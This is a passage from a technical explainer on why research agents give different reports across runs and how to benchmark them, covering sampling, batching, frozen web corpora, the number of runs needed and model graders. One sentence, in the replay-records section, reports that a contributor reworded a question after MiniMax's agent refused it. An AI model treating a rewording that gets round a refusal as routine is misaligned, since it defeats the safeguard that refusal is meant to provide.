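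A quota would do harm on a settled question such as the health effects of fine particles, because it would reserve two of the five places for documents that deny that the particles are harmful, if the search found any. An open-ended search for the best opposing evidence is safer, because if it finds very little, the agent can report that the opposing case is weak.

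## Running the same question again

An agent that looks for the best opposing evidence may find it in one run and miss it in the next. A tester can measure this by running the agent several times on the same question and comparing the answers, findings and sources. These can vary separately, so two reports may reach the same conclusion from entirely different pages, or cite the same pages and reach different conclusions.

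### Why two runs differ

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation by the part of the system where they arise. The table adapts that list to research agents.

| Cause | What changes between runs | What would hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Word sampling | The software picks a different token from the same probabilities | Temperature 0, or a fixed random seed |
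| Server batching | The probabilities themselves shift slightly | Software that always does its arithmetic in the same order |
| Search results and pages | A query returns different pages, or a page has new text | Stored copies of the results and pages |
| Failed steps | A page loads in one run and times out in another | Stored copies again |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model or the software that runs it | A fixed version, preferably on the user's own computers |

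To sample the next token, the software converts the model's score for each possible token into a probability. At temperature T, a token with score z gets the probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent can begin any of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring action has a probability of 45% at temperature 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5.

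At a temperature of 0.4, the default in GPT Researcher, the chance of taking the top-scoring action would be 93%. If a run involved 20 such choices, the chance of taking the top-scoring action every time would be about 21%.

Sampling is repeatable in principle because the software draws its random numbers from a formula, and the same starting value, or seed, produces the same numbers. But reusing a seed only helps if the probabilities are also the same, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that commercial services may promise only a best effort at this.

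Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, repeated runs often produce different texts, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds this up to 1,240.

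A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens have almost the same score, the model may choose a different one than it did in an earlier run.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but each word the model generates depends on the words before it, so the texts diverged further.

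When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, now offers a similar option that slows processing by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). People who run their own model can use this option, but subscribers to a commercial research agent cannot.

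The live web adds more variation. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well agents find material and organise it into a taxonomy. When 12 models worked from fixed material, one of the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points over three runs. Scores varied more when the agents searched for material themselves. These scores measure quality, and two quite different taxonomies can earn the same score, so the content may vary more than the scores do.

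Model updates are the hardest cause for a user to notice. A provider can change its servers or its model without changing the product's name, so a user who repeats a question months later may be using a different system. Updating open-source software can also change the default model.

### How one query changes a whole run

Suppose a user asks an agent twice whether the driving charge has made the city's air cleaner. The agent uses a step-by-step loop, and its model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two queries.

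| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First query | "driving charge cleaner air results" | "nitrogen dioxide monitoring before and after driving charge" |
| First page opened | The city's press release | A monitoring report that mentions the new electric buses |
| Next search | Other cities with driving charges | Emissions of the old diesel buses |
| Conclusion | The charge made the air cleaner | The air is cleaner, but the buses may explain much of the improvement |

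No later step in the first run is unreasonable. The agent simply never reads the page that would have told it about the buses.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how soon repeated runs diverge. He tested ReAct agents using four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs to search, and ran each model ten times per question. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions.

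Llama 3.1 70B diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where it diverged early and 85.8% where it diverged later. This fits Mehta's conclusion that the first query largely determines the course of a run. It doesn't prove that a different first query makes an agent less accurate, because difficult questions could cause both the early divergence and the errors.

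*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that call software tools, with 60% of the divergence starting in the first two steps. Vague instructions reduced agreement by 28% in the details that agents passed to their tools, a larger effect than the choice of model. A user can therefore probably make runs more alike by specifying the pollutant, the place and the period in the question.

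### Ten reports from Google's agent

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt to Google's commercial research agent ten times on 27 April 2026 and examined the complete reports. The median report had 5,292 words, mentioned 162 different named entities and cited 79 different web addresses.

The entities included hacking groups, countries, security products and attack techniques, in eleven classes. One model extracted them from the reports, and another merged different names for the same thing. Pykälä and Kaski then compared all 45 pairs of reports using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

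J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one report cites four pages, another cites nine, and three pages appear in both, the two reports cite ten different pages in all. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pages divided by that total, which is 3/10, or 0.3. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

The median similarity was 0.12 for named entities and just over 0.01 for web addresses. The table shows what these values mean for two reports of typical length.

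| Item | In each report | In both reports | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 162 | About 35 | 0.12 |
| Web addresses | 79 | One or two | Just over 0.01 |

A reader of one report would miss nearly four fifths of the entities in the other, and almost none of the sources in one report would help check the other. Pykälä and Kaski also counted how often two reports cited the same page next to the same entity. The median pair had four such matches out of 678 combinations.

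The runs overlapped most in the countries, other geopolitical actors and hacking groups they named, and had almost no overlap in security products, software targets and techniques. This is probably because there are only a few well-known hacking groups to name but thousands of products. For most types of entity, the number of different entities was still rising almost in a straight line at the tenth report.

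These figures come from one prompt and one system, and Pykälä and Kaski don't claim that they apply to others. They couldn't separate differences in searching from differences in writing because Google's interface doesn't allow it. They also didn't fully check how the software extracted and merged entities. If it treated two spellings of a product as two products, the measured overlap would be too low, though such mistakes are unlikely to explain a similarity as low as 0.12.

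Comparing exact addresses also understates how much the sources from two runs overlap, because the runs might cite different pages of the same government website, or the same article at two addresses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that AI search services cited in repeated runs, without requiring the same page. The typical similarity was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. These figures are higher partly because search services do a different task from research agents. Even so, half or more of the websites cited across two runs typically appeared in only one of them.

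### Which steps cause the variation

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tried to trace the variation to particular steps. They describe an agent's work as a series of rounds, each with three steps in which a model makes choices:

1. In the query step, the agent decides what to search for, or decides to stop.
2. In the summary step, it condenses the search results into notes.
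3. In the update step, it reasons about the notes and revises its view of what the evidence has established.

To compare the finished reports, the researchers extract each report's answer, cited web addresses and findings (single factual statements). A model then groups findings that express the same fact. For two runs with findings A and B, the difference is 1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|), where the fraction is called the cosine overlap. The total variance is the average difference over all pairs of runs. It is 0 if every run has the same findings and 1 if no two runs share any.

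Suppose three runs on the driving charge produce four, nine and four findings.

| Pair of runs | Findings in each | Shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 9 | 3 | 1 − 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 and 4 | 0 | 1 − 0/6 = 1.00 |

The total variance of the findings is the average of the last column, 0.75. For answers, the variance is the share of pairs of runs whose answers differ. If seven of ten runs end with the answer that the charge made the air cleaner and three with the answer that it didn't, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the variance is 0.47.

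In their first experiment, Zhai and colleagues tested a ReAct agent using the model Qwen3-30B on 20 questions from WebWalkerQA, a set of web-search questions with known answers. They kept the temperature at 0 except when raising it to 0.5 or 1.0 for one kind of step, either in a single round or in all of the first three. The agent answered each question ten times under each setting. The table averages the results over the three kinds of step and both raised temperatures.

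| Where they added randomness | Variance of answers | Variance of findings | Variance of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Round 2 only | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Round 3 only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| All three rounds | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Randomness in the first round alone caused almost as much variance as randomness in all three, because each later round builds on the first. The round in which randomness occurred mattered more than the amount, as doubling the temperature in the first round raised the variance of the findings only from 0.82 to 0.86.

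Randomness in the update step caused the most variance in findings, averaging 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the query step and 0.72 for the summary step. An agent can therefore read the same notes twice and draw different conclusions. The differences between steps are small for an experiment with 20 questions, so their ranking is less certain than the effect of timing.

Zhai and colleagues don't report the variance when every step runs at temperature 0, so some of the variance in the table may have causes other than the randomness they added. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 56% across the settings and showed no clear relation to variance, so there was no sign that a more random agent finds better answers by exploring more widely.

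### Making runs more alike

Setting the temperature to 0, the obvious remedy, did not make answers more consistent in the team's second experiment, which used the larger Qwen3-235B through a commercial service and 20 harder questions from DeepSearchQA. Two runs gave different answers 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 70% at temperature 0. Zhai and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to server batching, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by running the same model on a server that avoids the problem.

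Temperature 0 worked better on Mehta's shorter tasks, where the agent had only ten paragraphs to search. Small differences have fewer chances to grow in a short run. In five runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always repeated the same actions, while Llama took an average of 2.3 different paths. Changing the temperature may also not have the effect a user expects. At temperature 0.7, Gemini repeated its actions in over 99% of runs until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

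Zhai and colleagues therefore kept the temperature at 1 and changed how the agent worked. First, they made the model write its summaries and updates in a fixed format. The format for updates has separate entries for established facts, open questions, next searches, and contradictions or uncertainties. Second, they had the model propose several sets of queries and ran only the queries that appeared in every set. They used more sets in the early rounds, where randomness does the most harm. If the sets had no query in common, the agent used the first set.

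| Version of the agent | Accuracy | Variance of answers | Variance of findings | Variance of citations | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Fixed format for summaries | 28% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fixed format for updates | 32% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Fixed format for both | 36% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Agreed queries only | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
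| All remedies | 36% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The combined effect was to lower the average variance from 0.69 to 0.47, a reduction of about a third. The paper describes this as a 22% reduction, but 0.22 is the absolute drop.

Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. With only 20 questions, that is about two and a half more correct answers per run, so the gain needs confirmation on a larger set. It is still encouraging that the agent became more consistent without becoming less accurate. But even with all the remedies, two runs gave different answers 38% of the time.

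The fixed format seems safer than agreed queries, because it makes the agent record what it doesn't know. Agreed queries could cause omissions in an open-ended report. If only one of five proposed sets includes a query about the city's buses, the agent drops that query, and every run may then miss the buses. The runs would agree more, but the reports would be worse. Zhai and colleagues measured the accuracy of short answers, which wouldn't reveal this kind of omission.

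### Whether findings or sources vary more

The two studies seem to disagree about how much sources vary between runs. In the first experiment by Zhai and colleagues, citations varied less than findings, with average variances of 0.44 and 0.76. They conclude that agents retrieve fairly consistent evidence and vary mostly in the conclusions they draw from it. In the reports that Pykälä and Kaski collected, sources varied far more than entities.

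The results are confusing partly because they are on different scales. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of J corresponds to a cosine overlap of 2J/(1 + J). A similarity of 0.12 therefore becomes an overlap of 0.21, and 0.01 becomes 0.02. Subtracting these overlaps from 1 puts all the results on the scale that Zhai and colleagues use.

| Experiment | Findings or entities | Citations |
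|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, ten runs | About 0.79 (entities) | About 0.98 |
| Zhai and colleagues, first experiment | 0.76 (findings) | 0.44 |
| Zhai and colleagues, second experiment, original agent | 0.83 (findings) | 0.62 |

On this scale, the content of the reports varied by similar amounts. The results differ mainly on citations, and the design of the experiments can explain much of that difference.

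Zhai and colleagues deliberately kept the search results almost constant. They used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query and finished the first experiment within 50 hours. They also set the temperature to 0 for most of each run, so different runs often sent the same queries. Google's agent searched the live web without these restrictions, and it typically makes about 80 searches per run.

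The citation lists also differed in length. Reports in the first experiment by Zhai and colleagues cited six to eight addresses each, while the median report from Google's agent cited 79. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* found that, within each search service, answers with many citations overlapped about as much as answers with few. The kind of question probably matters more than the number of citations. Only a few pages may answer a question that has one correct answer, whereas thousands are relevant to an open-ended question about cybersecurity.

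Comparing findings is also stricter than comparing entities. Two reports that name the same hacking group share an entity, even if one blames the group for an attack and the other clears it, but they share a finding only if they make the same statement. Findings from the same reports would therefore usually vary more than entities, so Google's agent might have scored above 0.79 if Pykälä and Kaski had compared its findings.

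The two results are compatible. Agents can draw different findings from nearly the same sources, and an agent that searches the live web for an open-ended report can cite almost entirely different sources each time. The second situation is closer to how most people use commercial agents, but that result comes from a single prompt.

### When variation is harmless

Differences in wording are common but rarely matter. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5% of final texts matched exactly, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. But two texts can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, as with "nitrogen dioxide fell by 12%" and "nitrogen dioxide dropped 12%".

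Citing different sources can also be harmless, as long as each source supports its claim. If one report takes the 12% figure from the city's website and another takes it from the monitoring report, readers of either report can check it. The difference becomes a problem when someone needs to verify an earlier report but has only a newer one, because the newer citations may not cover the earlier claims.

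How much it matters that reports mention different things depends on what the user needs. Any of the ten cybersecurity reports will do for someone who wants three examples of vulnerable software, but someone who needs a list of all affected products can't rely on just one. Even ten may not be enough, as the reports kept naming new products. In that case, the variation helps a user who combines several runs, because each run adds products the others missed.

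Some changes are improvements. If the city corrects its 12% figure to 7%, a later report should contain the new figure.

A changed conclusion is more serious if the evidence hasn't changed. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested agents without web search. Each agent analysed every dataset three times to decide whether stock returns were predictable. For the three leading models, the chance that two runs disagreed was 12%, 15% and 20%. The small model Qwen3-32B reached the same conclusion in all three runs on only 45% of the datasets in which returns were unpredictable and 15% of those with a weak predictable pattern.

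When two runs draw opposite conclusions from identical data, at least one is wrong or too confident. A user who ran the agent only once would have no warning of this. For an open question, such as whether the driving charge reduced fine particles, conflicting reports may correctly show that the evidence is unsettled, even if neither report includes that caveat.

### Whether agreement means the answer is right

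Mehta found that agents were more often right when their runs resembled each other. A model was right 82% to 87% of the time when it took at most two different paths in ten runs, and 41% to 65% of the time when it took four or more.

Much of this difference arises because easy questions lead to both consistent behaviour and correct answers. When Mehta compared only easy questions, the gap fell to between 7 and 17 percentage points for three of the models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So consistency still helps predict correctness after accounting for question difficulty, but much less than it appears to in the raw figures.

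He also tested two ways of using agreement between three runs: taking the majority answer, and accepting an answer only if all three agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | All three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
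| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped, because the runs often made the same mistake. Requiring the runs to agree raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. It made almost no difference for Gemini.

Even for the three models that benefited, about one in eight unanimous answers was wrong. We can infer from the table that when the three runs didn't all agree, a single run was still right 58% to 71% of the time, so it is better to check an answer the runs disagree on than to reject it.

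Agreement between runs is least reassuring on hard questions. In 61 cases, a model took at most two paths on a hard question, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The rest were errors that a model made repeatedly. Models were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of all questions.

Asking the model how sure it is works even worse than checking whether its runs agree. Mehta measured how often each signal would pick out the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong. Guessing would score 50%. Agreement between runs scored 65% to 74%, and the models' own confidence ratings scored 48% to 55%.

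These agents gave short answers from ten supplied paragraphs, and current models are stronger than the four that Mehta tested. In a long report, a user would have to compare the runs claim by claim, since two runs may agree on the fall in nitrogen dioxide and disagree about its cause. Runs on the live web can also agree because the agent read copies of the same false press release each time.

Running an agent three times is therefore an easy way to find claims that need checking. The claims on which the reports conflict are the ones to check first, but the most important claims need checking even when the reports agree.

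### GPT Researcher's claim about determinism

According to its README, GPT Researcher addresses determinism and reliability "by offering stable performance and increased speed through parallelized agent work". Working in parallel makes a run faster, but it doesn't make two runs give the same answer.

Elovic used "determinism" to mean that a run always finishes. His 2023 code lets a run continue when a page fails to load, so two completed runs can use different pages.

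GPT Researcher isn't deterministic in the usual sense with its default settings. It uses a temperature of 0.4, searches the live web and sends its requests to models on OpenAI's servers, so all the causes of variation in the first table apply. A model also writes the list of sub-questions, so the plan can change from run to run. The list is fixed once a run has written it, which leaves fewer chances to diverge later than a step-by-step loop does, but Zhai and colleagues found that early differences matter most.

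The amount of variation between GPT Researcher's reports on the same question is unknown. Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Pykälä and Kaski tested the tool, and its makers give no figures.

A determined user could make the reports much more repeatable. The software allows a temperature of 0 and can work from a folder of the user's own documents instead of the web. It can also connect to a model on the user's own server, which could run SGLang in its deterministic mode. With the same documents, model and software version, two runs should then produce nearly the same report, including the same mistakes.

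This setup doesn't use the live web, which is the main reason to use a research agent for recent events. In a post on GPT Researcher's website, a contributor describes asking the agent who a certain programmer was and later getting a different answer because the agent had found new pages. An agent that repeated its first answer would have been more deterministic but out of date.

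## Comparing research agents with frozen sources, repeated runs and model graders

Anyone comparing two agents also has to choose between stored documents and the live web. Suppose agent A scores 62 out of 100 on a set of research questions and agent B scores 60. Agent A may be better, but it may also have searched on a day when the right pages ranked higher, or the grader may give higher scores to its style. A second test could then put B ahead.

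### Replacing the live web with stored pages

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers a free search service that runs on two fixed collections of web pages. One, ClueWeb22-B, has about 87 million English pages from 2022, mostly from heavily visited sites. The other has more than 180 million pages from December 2024, but their quality varies more.

The service has a search function, which uses embeddings to find the pages closest in meaning to a query, and a fetch function, which returns the stored text of a page. The stored text also matters for grading. If the city rewrites its page on the driving charge, a grader that opens the live page will check the agent's claim against text the agent never retrieved.

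With this service, the same query always returns the same pages in the same order. The reports can still vary, because the agent may write different queries.

Ning and colleagues tested several systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs. Where possible, they ran each system once with its usual commercial search service and once with ClueWeb22-B. GPT-4.1 mini graded the reports. It measured coverage against key points from the pages the original searchers had clicked on. For citations, it gave one point for full support and half a point for partial support. The table shows the results for GPT Researcher.

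| Measure | Live search | Frozen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Key points covered | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Key points contradicted | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Average support for cited claims | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Claims with a citation | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Clarity | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| Insight | 81.5 | 78.0 |

Of the five systems tested on both live search and the frozen ClueWeb22 corpus, GPT Researcher covered the most key points. Perplexity's agent, which ran only on live search, covered 72.5% but scored 55.7% for citation support. These 2025 results describe older versions of both products. GPT Researcher covered more key points on the frozen corpus than on live search, but this may not mean that it researched better there, because the key points came from clicked pages in the same corpus.

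The five systems kept almost the same order for coverage, and the only two that swapped places had been less than 0.1 points apart on live search. Scores on individual questions were much less stable, especially for citation support. An average over 1,000 questions can therefore stay about the same when the search service changes, even though the score on any one question may change.

For *DR3-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a separate small collection of web pages for each of 100 tasks. Volunteers supplied files such as reports, images and videos, and a model suggested related search terms. The team downloaded up to 100 results per term and sorted the pages into useful, misleading and irrelevant ones. They then wrote each question based on the useful pages, so the collection was certain to contain what the answer required. The largest collections average about 465 pages.

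Such a collection for the driving charge might include the monitoring report, an old article with the uncorrected 12% figure, and a page about parking fees. A tester could remove the old article, run the agent again and see whether its conclusion changed, which nobody can do on the live web. When Xie and colleagues removed the misleading pages from a sample of tasks, every model they tested improved significantly.

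Two models also ran with live search on some of the English tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.1 with the stored pages and 57.8 on the live web, while Qwen3-235B scored 48.3 and 48.0, so Gemini led by about nine or ten points either way. Qwen's total score barely changed, but it cited 36.3% of the necessary documents with the stored pages and only 28.0% on the live web.

### What a frozen corpus gives up

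Most commercial agents can't be tested on frozen sources because they use their own search systems. Ning and colleagues could test Perplexity's and OpenAI's products only on the live web. Xie and colleagues built their own agent and changed the model inside it, so their scores compare models rather than commercial products.

A frozen corpus also can't test how well an agent finds new information. LiveResearchBench, a 2025 benchmark with 100 tasks, uses the live web because its designers argue that research tasks should require current information that a model can't recall from its training. Their argument is strong, because a collection from 2022 can't show whether an agent would notice that a city corrected a figure last week.

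With live search, scores from different months aren't comparable, so someone choosing between two commercial agents should run both at about the same time. A frozen corpus is better for developers who want to know whether a change to their own agent improved it.

Even a repeatable result may hold for only one search tool. Xie and colleagues gave three models the same stored pages but varied the search method. The table shows the share of necessary documents that two of the models cited.

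| Search method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 49.51% | 36.15% | 13.36 points |
| Qwen embeddings | 37.16% | 35.64% | 1.52 points |
| BM25 keyword ranking | 31.25% | 22.60% | 8.65 points |

A tester who used only the Qwen embeddings would have found the two models about equally good at this.

### Records needed for a replay

A replay means rerunning or inspecting a run from stored records. The table lists what a tester needs to keep.

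| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact question and all prompts | A small change in wording can change the plan |
| Model version and date of the run | Providers update models without renaming the product |
| Agent software version and settings | Temperature and search limits affect the report |
| Queries and ranked results | They show whether the agent missed a page or never searched for it |
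| Copies of the pages, with dates | The live pages may change or disappear |
| Log of steps, errors and retries | A page that failed to load may explain a missing finding |
| Report, grading prompts and raw grades | Others can check the grading or repeat it with a new grader |

For *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept many of these records for 360 reports from nine research agents, so others can recalculate the scores without running the agents again. But the records have gaps. Baidu's agent DuMate didn't display its model version, so the team could only label its reports with the dates 18 and 19 September 2026. MiniMax's agent refused one question, and the contributor who reworded it didn't record the new wording, so nobody can repeat that run exactly.

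Stored pages are enough to inspect an old run but not always to repeat it, because the agent may write a new query that has no stored results. A full rerun needs a searchable corpus that can return results for any query.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Even with fixed sources, a comparison that runs each agent only once may rank the wrong one first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

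They then calculated how many runs are necessary to detect a real difference between two agents. If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs at least

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the typical σ of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. The table gives the results for the lowest, middle and highest σ in the experiment.

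| Real difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The formula also applies to research reports, but the figure of nine runs doesn't, because σ depends on the test. With fewer tasks, random variation averages out less, so σ is larger. If a benchmark had 100 tasks and each varied as much as these programming tasks, σ would be √5 times as large, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 45 runs per agent.

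Report scores may vary less than that, because a report can earn partial marks while a program either passes or fails. Xie and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.83, 0.85 and 1.33 points for three models over three runs. With these values, the formula gives three to seven runs to detect a 2-point difference. But three runs provide only a rough estimate of σ, and the stored pages removed one cause of variation, so a tester using the live web will probably need more runs.

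### Measuring consistency with the intraclass correlation

Two agents can have the same average score but differ in how predictable they are. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, suggest measuring this with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the average scores on different questions, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs on the same question. An ICC of 1 means every run on a question gives the same result, while an ICC near 0 means the choice of question explains almost none of the variation.

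Suppose two agents answer four questions four times each. The table shows how many of the four answers were right.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 16 |
| Agent B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 of 16 |

Agent A's averages on the four questions are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their variance is 0.208. Its runs all agree on questions 1 and 4 and have a variance of 0.25 on each of the other two, so the average variance between runs is 0.125. The ICC is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.125), or about 0.63. For agent B, the variance between questions is 0.042 and the average variance between runs is 0.292, so the ICC is about 0.13. Both agents are right half the time, but a user can predict much better which questions agent A will get right.

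Mustahsan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini deep research eight times per question. Its ICC was 0.62 on GAIA, the set of varied assistant tasks, and 0.66 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, so slightly more than a third of the variation in its results came from differences between runs of the same question. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. Both scores fall between these thresholds.

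The team argues that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. This rule is too strict, because the ICC also falls when an agent finds the questions about equally easy. An agent with a 95% chance of being right on every question would have an ICC of 0. On FRAMES, with search, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77.3% compared with 63.5%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 compared with 0.74). The published figures imply that GPT-5's variance between runs (σ_w²) was higher, at 0.089 compared with 0.063. But if its scores had differed as much between questions as GPT-4o's did, its ICC would have been 0.66. Most of the drop therefore came from GPT-5's scores varying less between questions. Comparing σ_w² directly avoids this problem.

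### More questions or more runs

A tester with a limited budget usually learns more from new questions than from repeating old ones. If an agent answers n questions T times each, the variance of its average score is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

With 400 runs in total, nT is 400 however the tester divides them, so only the first term changes. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a case where σ_b² is five times σ_w². Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Running 400 questions once each would lower it further, but the tester couldn't then measure how consistent the agent is.

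Both agents should answer the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set. For answers graded right or wrong, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose agents A and B answer 100 questions, with 18 that only A gets right and 8 that only B gets right. The test statistic is (|18 − 8| − 1)² / (18 + 8), or about 3.1, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A's lead of ten percentage points could therefore be due to chance.

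### Whether a grader repeats its own scores

Reports have no single correct answer, so most benchmarks use a language model to grade them, which adds variation to the scores. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score four aspects of each report five times. The tasks combined questions with images. The table gives the ICCs, which here compare differences between reports with differences between gradings of the same report.

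| What the grader scored | 54 reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 reports by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and analysis | 0.295 | 0.153 |
| Citations | 0.884 | 0.702 |
| Accuracy about the user's images | 0.273 | 0.506 |
| Match between the report's text and its own images | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| Overall score | 0.709 | 0.614 |

The grader was fairly consistent about citations but not about writing. Some of the figures for writing may be low because all the reports were about equally well written, which lowers an ICC even if the grader is consistent. That can't explain the inconsistency in the pass-or-fail judgements about the user's images, where two gradings of the same Gemini report agreed only 73.3% of the time. The very high figures for the report's own images may overstate the grader's consistency, because a report without any images the grader can score always gets zero.

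Averaging repeated gradings makes the scores more consistent. By a standard formula, averaging five gradings would raise the reliability of the writing scores from 0.295 to about 0.68 for the Gemini reports, and to about 0.47 for the GPT-5.4 reports. Averaging doesn't correct a preference that affects every grading.

### When two graders disagree

Different graders can give nearly the same total score but very different scores for individual criteria. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 grade the same set of reports, the average totals were 36.8 and 37.1. But Gemini gave 61.9 for writing and 28.4 for citations, while GPT-5.2 gave 45.8 and 39.9.

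Narrower questions produce better agreement. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints from 3,079 Chinese financial reports. A checkpoint might be whether a report on an oil company compares it with named competitors. The team ran ten models in the same research agent on 99 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna graded the results.

The two graders, DeepSeek and GPT-6-luna, agreed on 85.4% of the checkpoints. Their kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6-luna scored the reports 8.0 points lower on average, but both graders put 42 of the 45 pairs of agents in the same order. They never disagreed on the order of two agents whose DeepSeek scores were more than two points apart.

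The graders agreed much less on whether the reasoning in a report was sound. When the team gave them ten general rules about flaws such as unsupported inferences, the median kappa was only 0.16. On a rule about the qualifications in sources, DeepSeek found 341 problems and GPT-6-luna found 25, with eight in common. A grader needs more judgment to decide whether a conclusion is overstated than to check whether a report names a competitor, but questions of the first kind are often more important to a reader. The checkpoints measure only whether an analysis is present, so a report with false figures can pass them.

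The choice of checkpoints affected the ranking more than the choice of grader did. A single expert report typically covered only about half the analytical questions for its type of research. Keeping only the questions that one expert report addressed for each task raised average scores by 10.5 points and changed the order of about nine of the 45 pairs of agents.

### The order in which a grader sees the reports

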